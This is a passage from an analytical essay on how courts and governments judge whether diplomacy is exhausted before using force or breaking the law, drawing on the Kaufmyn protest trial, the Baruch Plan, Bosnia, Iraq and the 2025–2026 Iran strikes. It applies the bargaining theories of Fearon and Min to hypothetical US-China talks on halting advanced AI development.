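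If the judge gave California's standard instruction, Kaufmyn had to prove on the balance of probabilities, among other things, that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would have believed the act necessary. A guilty verdict doesn't show which of these the jurors doubted. They may have thought that AI was not dangerous, that the danger was too distant, that chaining one door would not reduce it, or that she could have protested from the pavement. The verdict is therefore poor evidence about whether lawful campaigning against AI had failed.

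Her statements made the case difficult to fit to the law. Before the trial, she said there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Although that is very soon for a catastrophe, it is a long time for an emergency. From jail, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she also gave surveillance, job losses and suicides as reasons for the protest. Courts expect people to take continuing harms of that kind to a legislature.

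Russell's evidence, as reported, was about how dangerous AI might be. Showing that no lawful option was left would have required different evidence, such as a record of approaches to legislators and regulators and their replies. Events since the protest suggest that such a record would have been incomplete. Gazetteer SF reports that Stop AI had begun to move its demonstrations from the companies to City Hall, where Kaufmyn hoped to win over the city's supervisors. Connor Leahy, who briefs American legislators on AI for the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that most people he spoke to in Congress had not heard about the issue and were often very concerned when they did. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four non-profit organisations sued five developers in November 2026 to freeze their most advanced work.

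### Using these tests for AI

In all these cases, courts ask what one side proposed, whether it was willing to change its position, and how the other side answered. In most of them, someone other than the party that wants to act decides whether the alternatives have run out. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ stated the rule that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

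On this evidence, the government with the hotline and a date for the next meeting would struggle to show that its negotiations had failed. If the talks had covered only the hotline, it would be in Georgia's position, because it would never have asked for a halt. If it had asked for one, it would still need to show that its rival had refused and that neither side had changed its position since. An agreement on one subject and a date for further talks suggest that the negotiations have at worst stalled.

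A dispute between the United States and China would probably have no outside judge. Neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so the Court could hear a case between them only if they agreed or a treaty provided for it. An AI treaty could include such a clause, giving each side a peaceful step to take when it thought the other had broken the treaty. The Court is slow, but it can order temporary measures. About two months after Georgia sued Russia, it ordered both states to refrain from racial discrimination. It took more than two and a half years to decide that it could not hear the case. An order within two months would come just inside the ten weeks of the training run, although a rival could ignore it.

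The rulings also don't settle how certain a government must be before it attacks. The ICJ lets a state go to court once there is no reasonable probability that more talks will succeed. The United States only had to make sincere efforts to negotiate before restricting shrimp imports. Applying either standard to an attack that could start a nuclear war makes little sense. None of these tests was written to permit force against an AI project, and Article 50 and the Charter's general ban on force both weigh against it. The tests also don't help a government decide the first question, how dangerous the project is, which in the Kaufmyn trial was a matter for twelve jurors and one expert witness.

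## Historical cases: force urged or used while talks continued

Leaders who fear a rival usually decide whether diplomacy is over without going to a court. Four cases help show how well they judge this: the calls for war on the Soviet Union after 1946, Bosnia in the 1990s, Iraq in 2003, and Iran, where the argument was still going on in December 2026. The important questions in each case are what the talks had achieved, who called them hopeless and on what evidence, what governments then did, and what people learned afterwards.

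### The Soviet Union, 1946 to 1950

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous use of atomic energy and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls to follow. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse.

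In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He expected the threat to work, but argued that if it failed, a war fought soon would at least be one in which only one side had atomic bombs. In a private letter of May 1948 he accepted that such a war might ruin western Europe and still thought it worth fighting. He based his view on Soviet conduct and his belief that time to act was running out. Some American officials agreed with him. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace.

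President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast a week later. NSC 68, a policy paper his advisers wrote in April 1950, had already considered the option and concluded that an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet leaders give in and would leave them able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. The option was even weaker in 1946, when Russell first urged it, because the United States had only about nine atomic bombs. The number was secret, so he was recommending an ultimatum without knowing whether the United States could carry it out.

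Russell was right that there was little time before the Soviet Union got the bomb. It tested one in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely, and the Baruch Plan never came into force. But the nuclear war he expected did not follow. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and to cap their long-range missiles in 1972. None of those agreements was on offer in 1946. Talks did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but the world has so far avoided, by other means, the nuclear war that advocates of preventive war wanted to prevent. By 1955 Russell himself favoured diplomacy, and that year he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully, since both sides now had hydrogen bombs.

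Decades without nuclear war don't show that the risk was small. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and if they had fought, few people would be left to conclude that the risk had been large. Those decades do show that a government can fail to keep a rival from getting the weapon, even if it thought that outcome would be decisive, and still have peaceful options.

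### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

In Bosnia, negotiators kept drawing up peace plans while mass killing was under way. The war began in April 1992 between the mainly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) government, Croat forces, and Bosnian Serb forces backed by Serbia. It killed about 100,000 people. Mediators produced one plan before the fighting started, two in 1993 and another in 1994. The Bosnian Serbs rejected the plan of early 1993, which would have divided the country into ten provinces, and the 1994 plan, which gave them 49 per cent of the land when they held about 70. The Bosnian government withdrew its consent to the pre-war plan and turned down the terms of the other 1993 plan. The two sides repeatedly agreed to ceasefires and broke them.

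Critics who called these talks hopeless included Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, and several American diplomats who resigned in protest in 1992 and 1993. They could point to broken promises, besieged cities and deaths. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers on the ground, resisted air strikes. David Owen, the European Community's mediator, blamed the United States for giving the ten-province plan too little support. If he was right, diplomacy had not failed in early 1993, and a stronger push for the plan might have ended the war two years sooner.

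In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. On 28 August a shell killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo. NATO began bombing two days later, and on 21 November the parties agreed peace terms at Dayton, Ohio. The settlement gave the Serbs 49 per cent of the country, the same share they had refused in 1994. Four years later UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported that the world had tried to negotiate with a murderous regime and that it had taken force to stop the killing.

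Bosnia is the strongest case for the view that governments can keep talks going after they have stopped being useful. Under the comparative reading of last resort, force may have been the better option well before August 1995, because every month of waiting did known harm. Even so, the case gives little support to an adviser who wants to replace talks with force. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were retaking territory that summer, which probably did as much as the bombing to change the Serb position. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, had gained the authority to negotiate for the Bosnian Serbs just before the bombing began. The American envoy, Richard Holbrooke, kept negotiating throughout the bombing and got the parties to accept basic principles on 8 September, before the bombing ended.

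Earlier strikes might not have worked either. When NATO bombed a Bosnian Serb ammunition depot in May 1995, Serb forces took more than 350 peacekeepers hostage, and the strikes stopped. Commanders moved exposed peacekeepers out of reach before the August campaign. NATO also had support that a state acting alone would lack. In 1993 the Security Council had authorised air power to protect the safe areas, and the recognised government of Bosnia wanted it.

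### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to prove that it had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Inspectors returned that month after four years away and carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that Iraq had begun to destroy missiles that broke the UN's range limit. He said the remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

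Ten days later President George W. Bush said that Iraq had used diplomacy to gain time, and gave its leader, Saddam Hussein, 48 hours to leave the country. Bush had some grounds for distrust, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s and could not fully account for weapons it claimed to have destroyed. Blix thought that the American troops massing nearby had helped his teams get access, but those troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely. A deployment that helps talks also sets a deadline for them, and this deadline depended on logistics and the weather rather than on how much time the inspectors needed.

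The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991, though they thought Saddam hoped to restart production once sanctions ended. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

In 2016 a British public inquiry led by John Chilcot found that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion of Iraq before the peaceful options for disarmament had run out, and that "military action at that time was not a last resort." It also found that there had been no imminent threat, that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue, and that the government had presented its intelligence with unjustified certainty. The finding about peaceful options would have held even if Iraq had been hiding weapons, because inspectors were at work in March 2003 and had asked for a limited time to finish.

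The legal case for the invasion also differed from the public one. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) points out that the United States argued Iraq had broken the terms of a 1991 Security Council ceasefire resolution, rather than claiming a right of preventive self-defence.

### Iran, 2012 to 2026

#### The warning of 2012

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, while weapons generally need about 90. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a drawing of a bomb with a red line near the top. He said Iran would finish the middle stage of enrichment by the following spring or summer, and could then be months or even weeks from having enough material for a bomb. His defence minister, Ehud Barak, had warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone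 of immunity" by moving enrichment into Fordow, a plant too deep inside a mountain for Israeli bombs to reach.

In October 2012, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, judged that Iran was not doing the work needed to produce weapons, according to a report later leaked to the press. American and Iranian officials were meanwhile starting secret talks in Oman. An interim deal in November 2013 stopped Iran's medium-level enrichment, and in July 2015 Iran accepted a longer agreement with the United States and five other powers. It limited Iran's uranium stockpile, barred enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years, and lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

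Fordow kept operating after 2012, so Barak's window closed, yet diplomacy later dealt with the plant he had called unreachable. The threat of force may have helped, since Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below Netanyahu's line, partly by converting some of it into a form that is harder to enrich. Opponents of the 2015 agreement objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

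#### The strikes of June 2025

American and Iranian negotiators met five times between April and May 2025 and scheduled a sixth round for 15 June. They had not settled whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Israel attacked on 13 June. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and three days later the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

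In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the United States told the Security Council that it had acted "because peaceful measures were exhausted", but also that it remained committed to pursuing a deal. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) maintains that by June 2025 the talks were clearly "fruitless". A critic replies in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) that the talks ended because Israel attacked in the middle of them. The scheduled sixth round supports the critic. It might well have failed, since five rounds had not settled the central dispute, but with that session scheduled and a possible compromise in view, the talks had stalled rather than failed.

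The bombing did delay Iran. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements, opposed the strikes. Its *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that before the bombing Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and probably finished warheads within six months. Afterwards both steps would have taken longer. But about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived in tunnels at Isfahan, and so did Iran's knowledge of how to use it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day that Israel attacked, but the visit never took place. Iran then shut them out of the bombed sites.

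#### Nine days in February 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026 with Oman as mediator, while American forces gathered in the region. On 19 February Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to reach a deal, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026). Negotiators held their third round in Geneva on 26 February and agreed to hold technical talks within days. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, one day before the 10-day deadline.

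Iran did not publish its offer, but an official familiar with the talks described it to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Iran would pause enrichment, accept monitoring, and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further. After the pause, it wanted to make fuel for reactors it planned to build. The United States wanted a longer pause followed by a token programme, and offered free nuclear fuel forever. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how long the pause would last and what would follow it.

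People close to the talks disagreed about their prospects. The Omani foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, said in a CBS News interview on 27 February that a deal was "within our reach" (*Full Transcript*). According to see.mv, he also thought the two sides could settle every issue within three months. Trump said the same day that he was "not happy" with the way Iran was negotiating. After the attack, American officials said Iran had never been serious, because it had refused the free fuel and would not discuss its missiles. Arab News relates a Guardian report that Britain's national security adviser, Jonathan Powell, had attended the final round and thought Iran's proposals significant enough to prevent a rush to war. A spokesperson for the British prime minister denied that Powell had been part of those talks, Reuters (2026) reports.

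None of these witnesses is neutral. A mediator wants his talks to look promising, and the American officials, speaking after the war, had to justify it. The Arms Control Association, which thinks the United States had not exhausted diplomacy, concedes that Iran wanted a larger enrichment programme than it needed and that the United States could not have accepted it politically. It also thinks Iran had probably not made its final offer. The meeting planned for the following days would have been an easy way to find out whether Iran would offer more.

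The nuclear threat was a weak reason not to wait three months, or even a week. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said days after the attack that his agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons, and he answered "no" when an interviewer asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb. Shortly before the war, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that Iran was not enriching uranium. There may have been another reason not to wait. *An Unserious Justification* cites reports that the date of the attack depended on a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who died in the opening strikes. Such a chance is not evidence of whether the talks could succeed.

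Albusaidi later blamed Israel's leaders for persuading Trump that Iran would surrender soon after the first strike. If he is right, overestimating what force could do influenced the decision as much as doubts about the talks did. Under the waiting rule, either error makes diplomacy look exhausted too soon.

Iran's missiles make it harder to judge whether the talks had failed. American officials said that Iran could make 100 a month, and Netanyahu wanted any deal to limit their range and to end Iran's support for allied militias. Iran had made an offer on uranium but would not make one on missiles, so the answer depends on what a sufficient agreement had to cover. Trump also said that Iranian missiles could soon reach America. Past forecasts of that danger have been unreliable. In 1999 American intelligence expected that the United States would probably face Iranian intercontinental missiles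 by 2015. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran might need until 2035 or longer to build up to 60 of them, if it decided to try.

#### The claim that diplomacy was exhausted

On 2 March the White House (2026) told Congress that it had acted after "repeated efforts to achieve a diplomatic solution". On 10 March the United States told the Security Council that "peaceful measures have once again been attempted and exhausted" (US Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). It had made almost the same claim less than nine months earlier. If no peaceful route had had a realistic chance in June 2025, the February talks would have been pointless from the start, yet Trump's government described them as an intense effort to reach a settlement.

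The government could reply that the June strikes had changed Iran's position and made negotiation viable again after it had failed. That is possible, since by February Iran had lost both of its operating enrichment plants and was offering to pause enrichment for years. But if negotiation can become viable again, an earlier finding that it had failed cannot justify a new attack. The government would have to show that the February talks had failed too.

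Lawyers disputed the claim even before the attack. The *Expert Q&A* argued that a strike would not meet the condition of necessity, because no Iranian attack was imminent and the talks were an alternative to force. It reasoned that the United States had not concluded that negotiation was futile as long as it kept negotiating, and that if the United States broke off the talks, others could ask whether its pessimism was reasonable. It added that even a genuine deadlock would not by itself create a right to attack.

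The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave the fullest official defence on 21 April 2026. He argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since June 2025 at the latest, that the parties had only paused it to negotiate, and that a state in a continuing conflict does not have to prove again that each new use of force is necessary. He also argued that a state should not lose its right of self-defence because it tried in good faith to end the fighting by other means. The second argument is fair, because a government that would lose its legal position by pausing to talk would have less reason to pause.

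The critic of his memorandum answers that Trump had announced the "official end" of the June war at the time, and that the State Department had listed it among the wars Trump had ended. The critic also argues that the existence of a conflict determines which rules govern the fighting but has no bearing on whether a state may start to attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's full invasion of 2022 lawful. Under American policy in 2016, necessity and proportionality also still applied during a conflict.

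If Rubinstein is right, the United States did not legally have to show that peaceful means had run out. His claim that the February strikes would pass that test anyway is only a fallback. The government's most detailed legal argument therefore does little to support its statement to the Security Council.

Rubinstein argued in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has a bomb. Most supporters of the last-window doctrine state it more narrowly, requiring a clear commitment to attack. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the American position after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The United States joined a unanimous Security Council condemnation and said that the capacity to destroy another state did not by itself justify defensive force.

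Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) is by scholars more sympathetic to Israel, who had accepted the June 2025 attack as part of a continuing war of self-defence against Iran and its allied militias. They thought Israel's best argument in 2026 was that it still faced the same attack and had a last window to strike. They found this harder to accept than in 2025, because ceasefires had reduced the fighting and the June strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back.

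They also noticed that many governments criticised the operation less than the lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Spain and Italy called it unlawful, and Russia and China condemned it. The scholars suggest that some governments, particularly after Iran's rulers killed thousands of protesters in January, regarded the operation as illegal but legitimate, as many had regarded NATO's war over Kosovo. They also discuss a right of self-preservation, the idea that law cannot oblige a state to wait for its own destruction when the Security Council is paralysed. A government afraid of superintelligence could make almost the same argument, and so could the rival it planned to attack.

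#### What the war did to later talks

The fighting spread quickly. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By late April the war had killed thousands of people and displaced millions.

*The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) describes how diplomacy between the United States and Iran continued after fighting began. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad collapsed, and on 13 April the United States announced a blockade of Iranian ports. In mid-June the two countries' presidents signed a memorandum. On 7 July, after Iranian attacks on three tankers, the United States resumed bombing and said that the truce had ended. Khachatryan argues that neither side's conduct fits the law of self-defence, because each treated the other's breach of an agreement as permission to attack.

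Envoys did not communicate again until 23 September, when they exchanged messages through mediators in New York, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). Vice President JD Vance then wrote to Iran to propose direct talks. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister called the letter positive but saw no need to meet, and that on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026) reports that he was inclined to resume attacks in the new year if there was no agreement, though indirect talks were continuing.

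On 4 December, Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States and Iran had no direct talks planned. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting, and American officials refused to make concessions in exchange for one. Qatar was still carrying messages, and Pakistan had invited both sides to Islamabad. Three days earlier, a Qatari official had said he still hoped for a breakthrough (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

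The war added disputes over the strait, the blockade and the order of concessions to talks that had been mainly about enrichment. It also left Iran's enriched uranium uncounted. On 13 November the IAEA asked for access to Isfahan as soon as possible, because vehicles were moving regularly near the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps the uranium. Trump still says that bombing Iran was necessary and that he would do it again. He may yet get better terms than Iran offered in Geneva, but nine months later he had no nuclear agreement.

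### What can be learned from four cases

Nobody knows what would have happened if these governments had chosen differently. The technical talks planned for March 2026 might have quickly broken down. NATO strikes in 1993 might have saved Srebrenica, or they might have led Serb forces to capture more peacekeepers. It is more certain that further inspections in Iraq would have found no stockpiles, because there were none, but Saddam might have rebuilt them after sanctions ended.

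We also can't tell from four famous cases how often people are wrong when they declare that talks have failed. People remember these cases because they ended in war, mass killing or a narrow escape. If a minister proposes an attack and loses the argument, and the danger then fades, there is little to write about.

Choosing other cases would also change the impression. In June 1994 the American government considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang for talks, and in October the two countries agreed to freeze the plant. In 2000 this looked like a success for diplomacy, but the agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Supporters of force can reasonably say that the talks gained eight years but failed to keep North Korea from getting the bomb. Their opponents can reply that a war in 1994 might have destroyed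 Seoul, and that North Korea's bomb has not so far led to war.

The cases are useful for comparing kinds of evidence. People who wanted force in Bosnia could cite killings that continued during the talks and signed agreements that one side kept breaking. In Iraq and Iran, governments relied on forecasts about weapons, which inspectors with access to some of the sites disputed before the attack. A forecast can still be right, as Russell's was about the Soviet bomb. But when a neutral body is already checking the forecast and asks for more time, refusing is clearly risky, and in Iraq it led to great harm.

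### How an AI project differs from a weapons programme

The Soviet case reassures people because deterrence has worked so far. Neither side would use its bombs if it expected to be destroyed in return. Deterrence does not help a government that fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligent system, because a threat can make the developers more careful but cannot deter an accident. But the rival's project would also endanger the rival itself. Stalin had little to fear from his own bombs, whereas a system that escaped control could kill the people who built it. If both governments believe this, they have a reason the Soviet Union lacked in 1946 to reach an agreement.

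Evidence would be harder to get for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a country has enriched it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most states to let them. No comparable body has a right to inspect AI projects, and experts don't agree on a measurement equivalent to 90 per cent enrichment. A developer may also use the same computers for a commercial product and for the research that a rival fears. If a government claimed it was running out of time to act, there would be no equivalent of Blix or Grossi to confirm or contradict it.

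Force would probably also leave more of an AI project intact than it left of Iran's nuclear program. The June 2025 strikes destroyed buildings, but the uranium and the expertise survived, and software is far easier to copy than enriched uranium is to replace. An attack on an AI project might therefore only delay it. The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Iran or the Bosnian Serbs. The governments that attacked those three took serious risks, but they did not risk nuclear retaliation from their targets.

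## Why actors declare diplomacy hopeless too early, or keep it alive too long

The people best placed to judge whether talks have failed usually have a stake in the answer. A government that wants to use force benefits from saying that they have failed, because allies can then join it without seeming to abandon diplomacy, and voters can believe that it had no choice. A government that wants to finish a project benefits from saying that the talks are going well, because it can ask its critics to be patient while the work continues. Either claim can be sincere, since the same vague message may look like a refusal to officials who have spent months planning an attack and like progress to a negotiator who has spent months on a draft.

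A government that plans an attack also has a reason not to announce that talks have failed, because that would warn the target. It may prefer to keep the next meeting on the calendar. American and Iranian negotiators still had talks scheduled when the bombing began in June 2025 and again in February 2026, and any government that remembers this will find the next invitation harder to trust.

Campaigners face smaller versions of these temptations. An activist who calls lawful protest useless may attract followers who are impatient with it, while the staff of a campaign group depend on donors who believe campaigning works.

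### Why honest talk is difficult

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why two governments often can't find out by talking whether a deal exists, even when both would lose by fighting. War destroys lives and wealth, so the two sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would produce. If one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything in dispute, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its value in a war, then fighting is worth 70 per cent of the prize to the stronger side and 10 per cent to the weaker. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 per cent. Under broad conditions some such range exists, so "no deal is possible" is rarely literally true.

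One obstacle is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. A government that would give way has the same reason to threaten war as one that would fight, so its rival learns little from the threat. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had expected "some blustering" and discounted the warning. Meanwhile the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with a British plan for a conference to mediate. Britain believed him, which may be why its foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

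Talks between Russia and Japan before their 1904 war looked hopeless because Russia misjudged Japan. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria in 1903 because its leaders thought Japan would never dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff estimated that Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, and Japan knew far more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's. If the Russians had known what he knew, they might have offered more. But Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work, and Russia would not have believed mere boasts.

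A government can make its words more believable by taking steps it would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Such signals can make war more likely, because a government may deliberately run a real risk of fighting to prove its resolve.

AI developers also hide what they know. A country that is behind has reason to exaggerate the danger, since a halt would help it catch up, while a country that is ahead has reason to play it down. Calling for a pause or refusing one is therefore weak evidence of what a government believes. A government's offer to stop its own work first is stronger evidence, because it means giving up progress, and a government that only wanted to catch up would be less likely to make it.

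### Why a shrinking lead makes waiting look worse

Fearon's other obstacle, the commitment problem, remains even if neither side hides anything. A deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make it comply. This problem is the most rigorous version of the closing-window argument.

Suppose two governments dispute something that is worth 1 a year to whoever controls it, and both value a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit this year. Controlling it forever is then worth 10. The rising government has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but from next year its chance will be 80 per cent. Fighting a war reduces the declining government's payoff by 1.

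If the declining government attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, so its rival could demand nine-tenths of the prize and leave it just enough to prefer peace. A tenth of the prize every year from next year is worth 0.9 today, so waiting would bring only 1.9 even if the rival conceded everything for the first year. Both governments would do better under a permanent split that gave the declining one 65 per cent. It would get 6.5 instead of 6, and its rival would get 3.5 instead of 3 at most. But nothing would make the rival keep to that split once its chance of winning had risen.

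In general, the declining government gains by attacking when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining government's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. If the rival's chance rose only from 30 to 33 per cent, generous terms in the first year could make up for the decline, and the declining government would gain nothing by attacking. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, destroys the bargain in preventive wars, attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and other commitment problems.

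Nobody in this model is mistaken or malicious. The declining government fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's obstacles to states racing to superintelligence. It finds the commitment problem more dangerous and claims that this problem creates a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a sudden and overwhelming advantage has reason to agree.

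The same model gives a reason to doubt that a closing window makes talks hopeless. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. For AI, that could mean inspected limits on computing power, or a share in the resulting technology. If an adviser believes that no promise will hold after the rival has won the race, the agreement needs measures like these. A government that has asked only for promises has not tried this kind of deal. But such a deal depends on inspection, and if inspectors could not detect a secret project, the adviser's pessimism would be justified.

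Fearon also considers an extreme case in which striking first is so valuable that no peace can hold. This happens when attacking rather than being attacked raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts this explains many wars. Leaders in 1914 exaggerated the advantage of attacking, yet they had all lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

The model applies better to fear of domination than to fear of losing control, because a rival that expected its own system to escape would gain nothing from breaking an agreed limit.

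People may also fight more readily when they merely expect things to get worse. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had players repeatedly decide whether to leave things as they were or challenge a rival, while the game's economic prospects worsened, stayed constant or improved. Conflict was most frequent when prospects worsened and least frequent when they improved. A survey on relations between the United States and China supported the finding's relevance outside the laboratory. Players in a game do not risk lives, and cabinets take longer to decide. But if the result holds even roughly, whoever supplies a government's forecast of decline has some influence over whether it fights.

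### Talking to gain time

Governments that suspect their opponents of stalling are often right. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) distinguishes sincere negotiation, in which the parties would prefer an agreement to none, from insincere negotiation, in which at least one party has another aim, usually to shift the blame for the war or gain time to regroup.

Min collected every negotiation he could find in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using more than 350 sources. Of the 189 periods of talks he found, only 49, about 26 per cent, ended the war. Talks that the warring parties sought themselves ended it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for talks that outsiders pressed on them. Min cannot observe intentions, so he uses outside pressure as a sign that talks are more likely to be insincere. This sign is imperfect, since American and Mexican pressure brought about the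 talks that ended a Central American war in 1906 within a day.

He then compared the fighting in the 60 days before and after each failed negotiation. The balance on the battlefield shifted after talks failed, often towards the side that had originally been attacked, and the shift was largest after the first failed round. Min thinks this happens because a lull lets the less prepared side mobilise. When he placed imaginary talks at random dates in the data, no such shift followed, so the passage of time alone is less likely to explain it. But a sincere negotiation that fails would also produce a lull, so the shift doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

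Leaders accuse each other of using talks to buy time, and do it themselves. During the Falklands War in 1982, Margaret Thatcher told an interviewer that Argentina would drag talks out until Britain could no longer use force. British ships were crossing the Atlantic while American and UN mediators passed proposals back and forth. In October 2022 Ukraine refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire because it feared Russia would use the time to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive. Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan. Min criticises American diplomats who wrote as if only Communist or non-Western governments negotiated this way.

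In his figures, any single round of talks has poor prospects, but diplomacy as a whole does better. Each of the 49 successful negotiations ended a different war, so more than half of the 92 wars ended in talks, although some of those talks only settled the terms of a surrender. About half of the wars had more than one round. In Korea, the United Nations side suspended the armistice talks indefinitely in October 1952, after months of deadlock over prisoners of war. The talks resumed in April 1953 and produced an armistice that July.

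All these talks took place after fighting had begun, when each side was learning from battles how strong the other was. Negotiators lack that information before a war, and Min's sample leaves out every crisis that diplomacy settled before fighting began. His percentages therefore can't be used to predict whether AI talks will succeed. The warning about delay applies better to AI, since delay helps an unfinished project much as it helps an unprepared army, unless work stops during the talks.

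### How people judge an opponent's offer

Even an observer with no stake in the outcome can misjudge talks, because people think less of an offer when it comes from an opponent, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. In an early American experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

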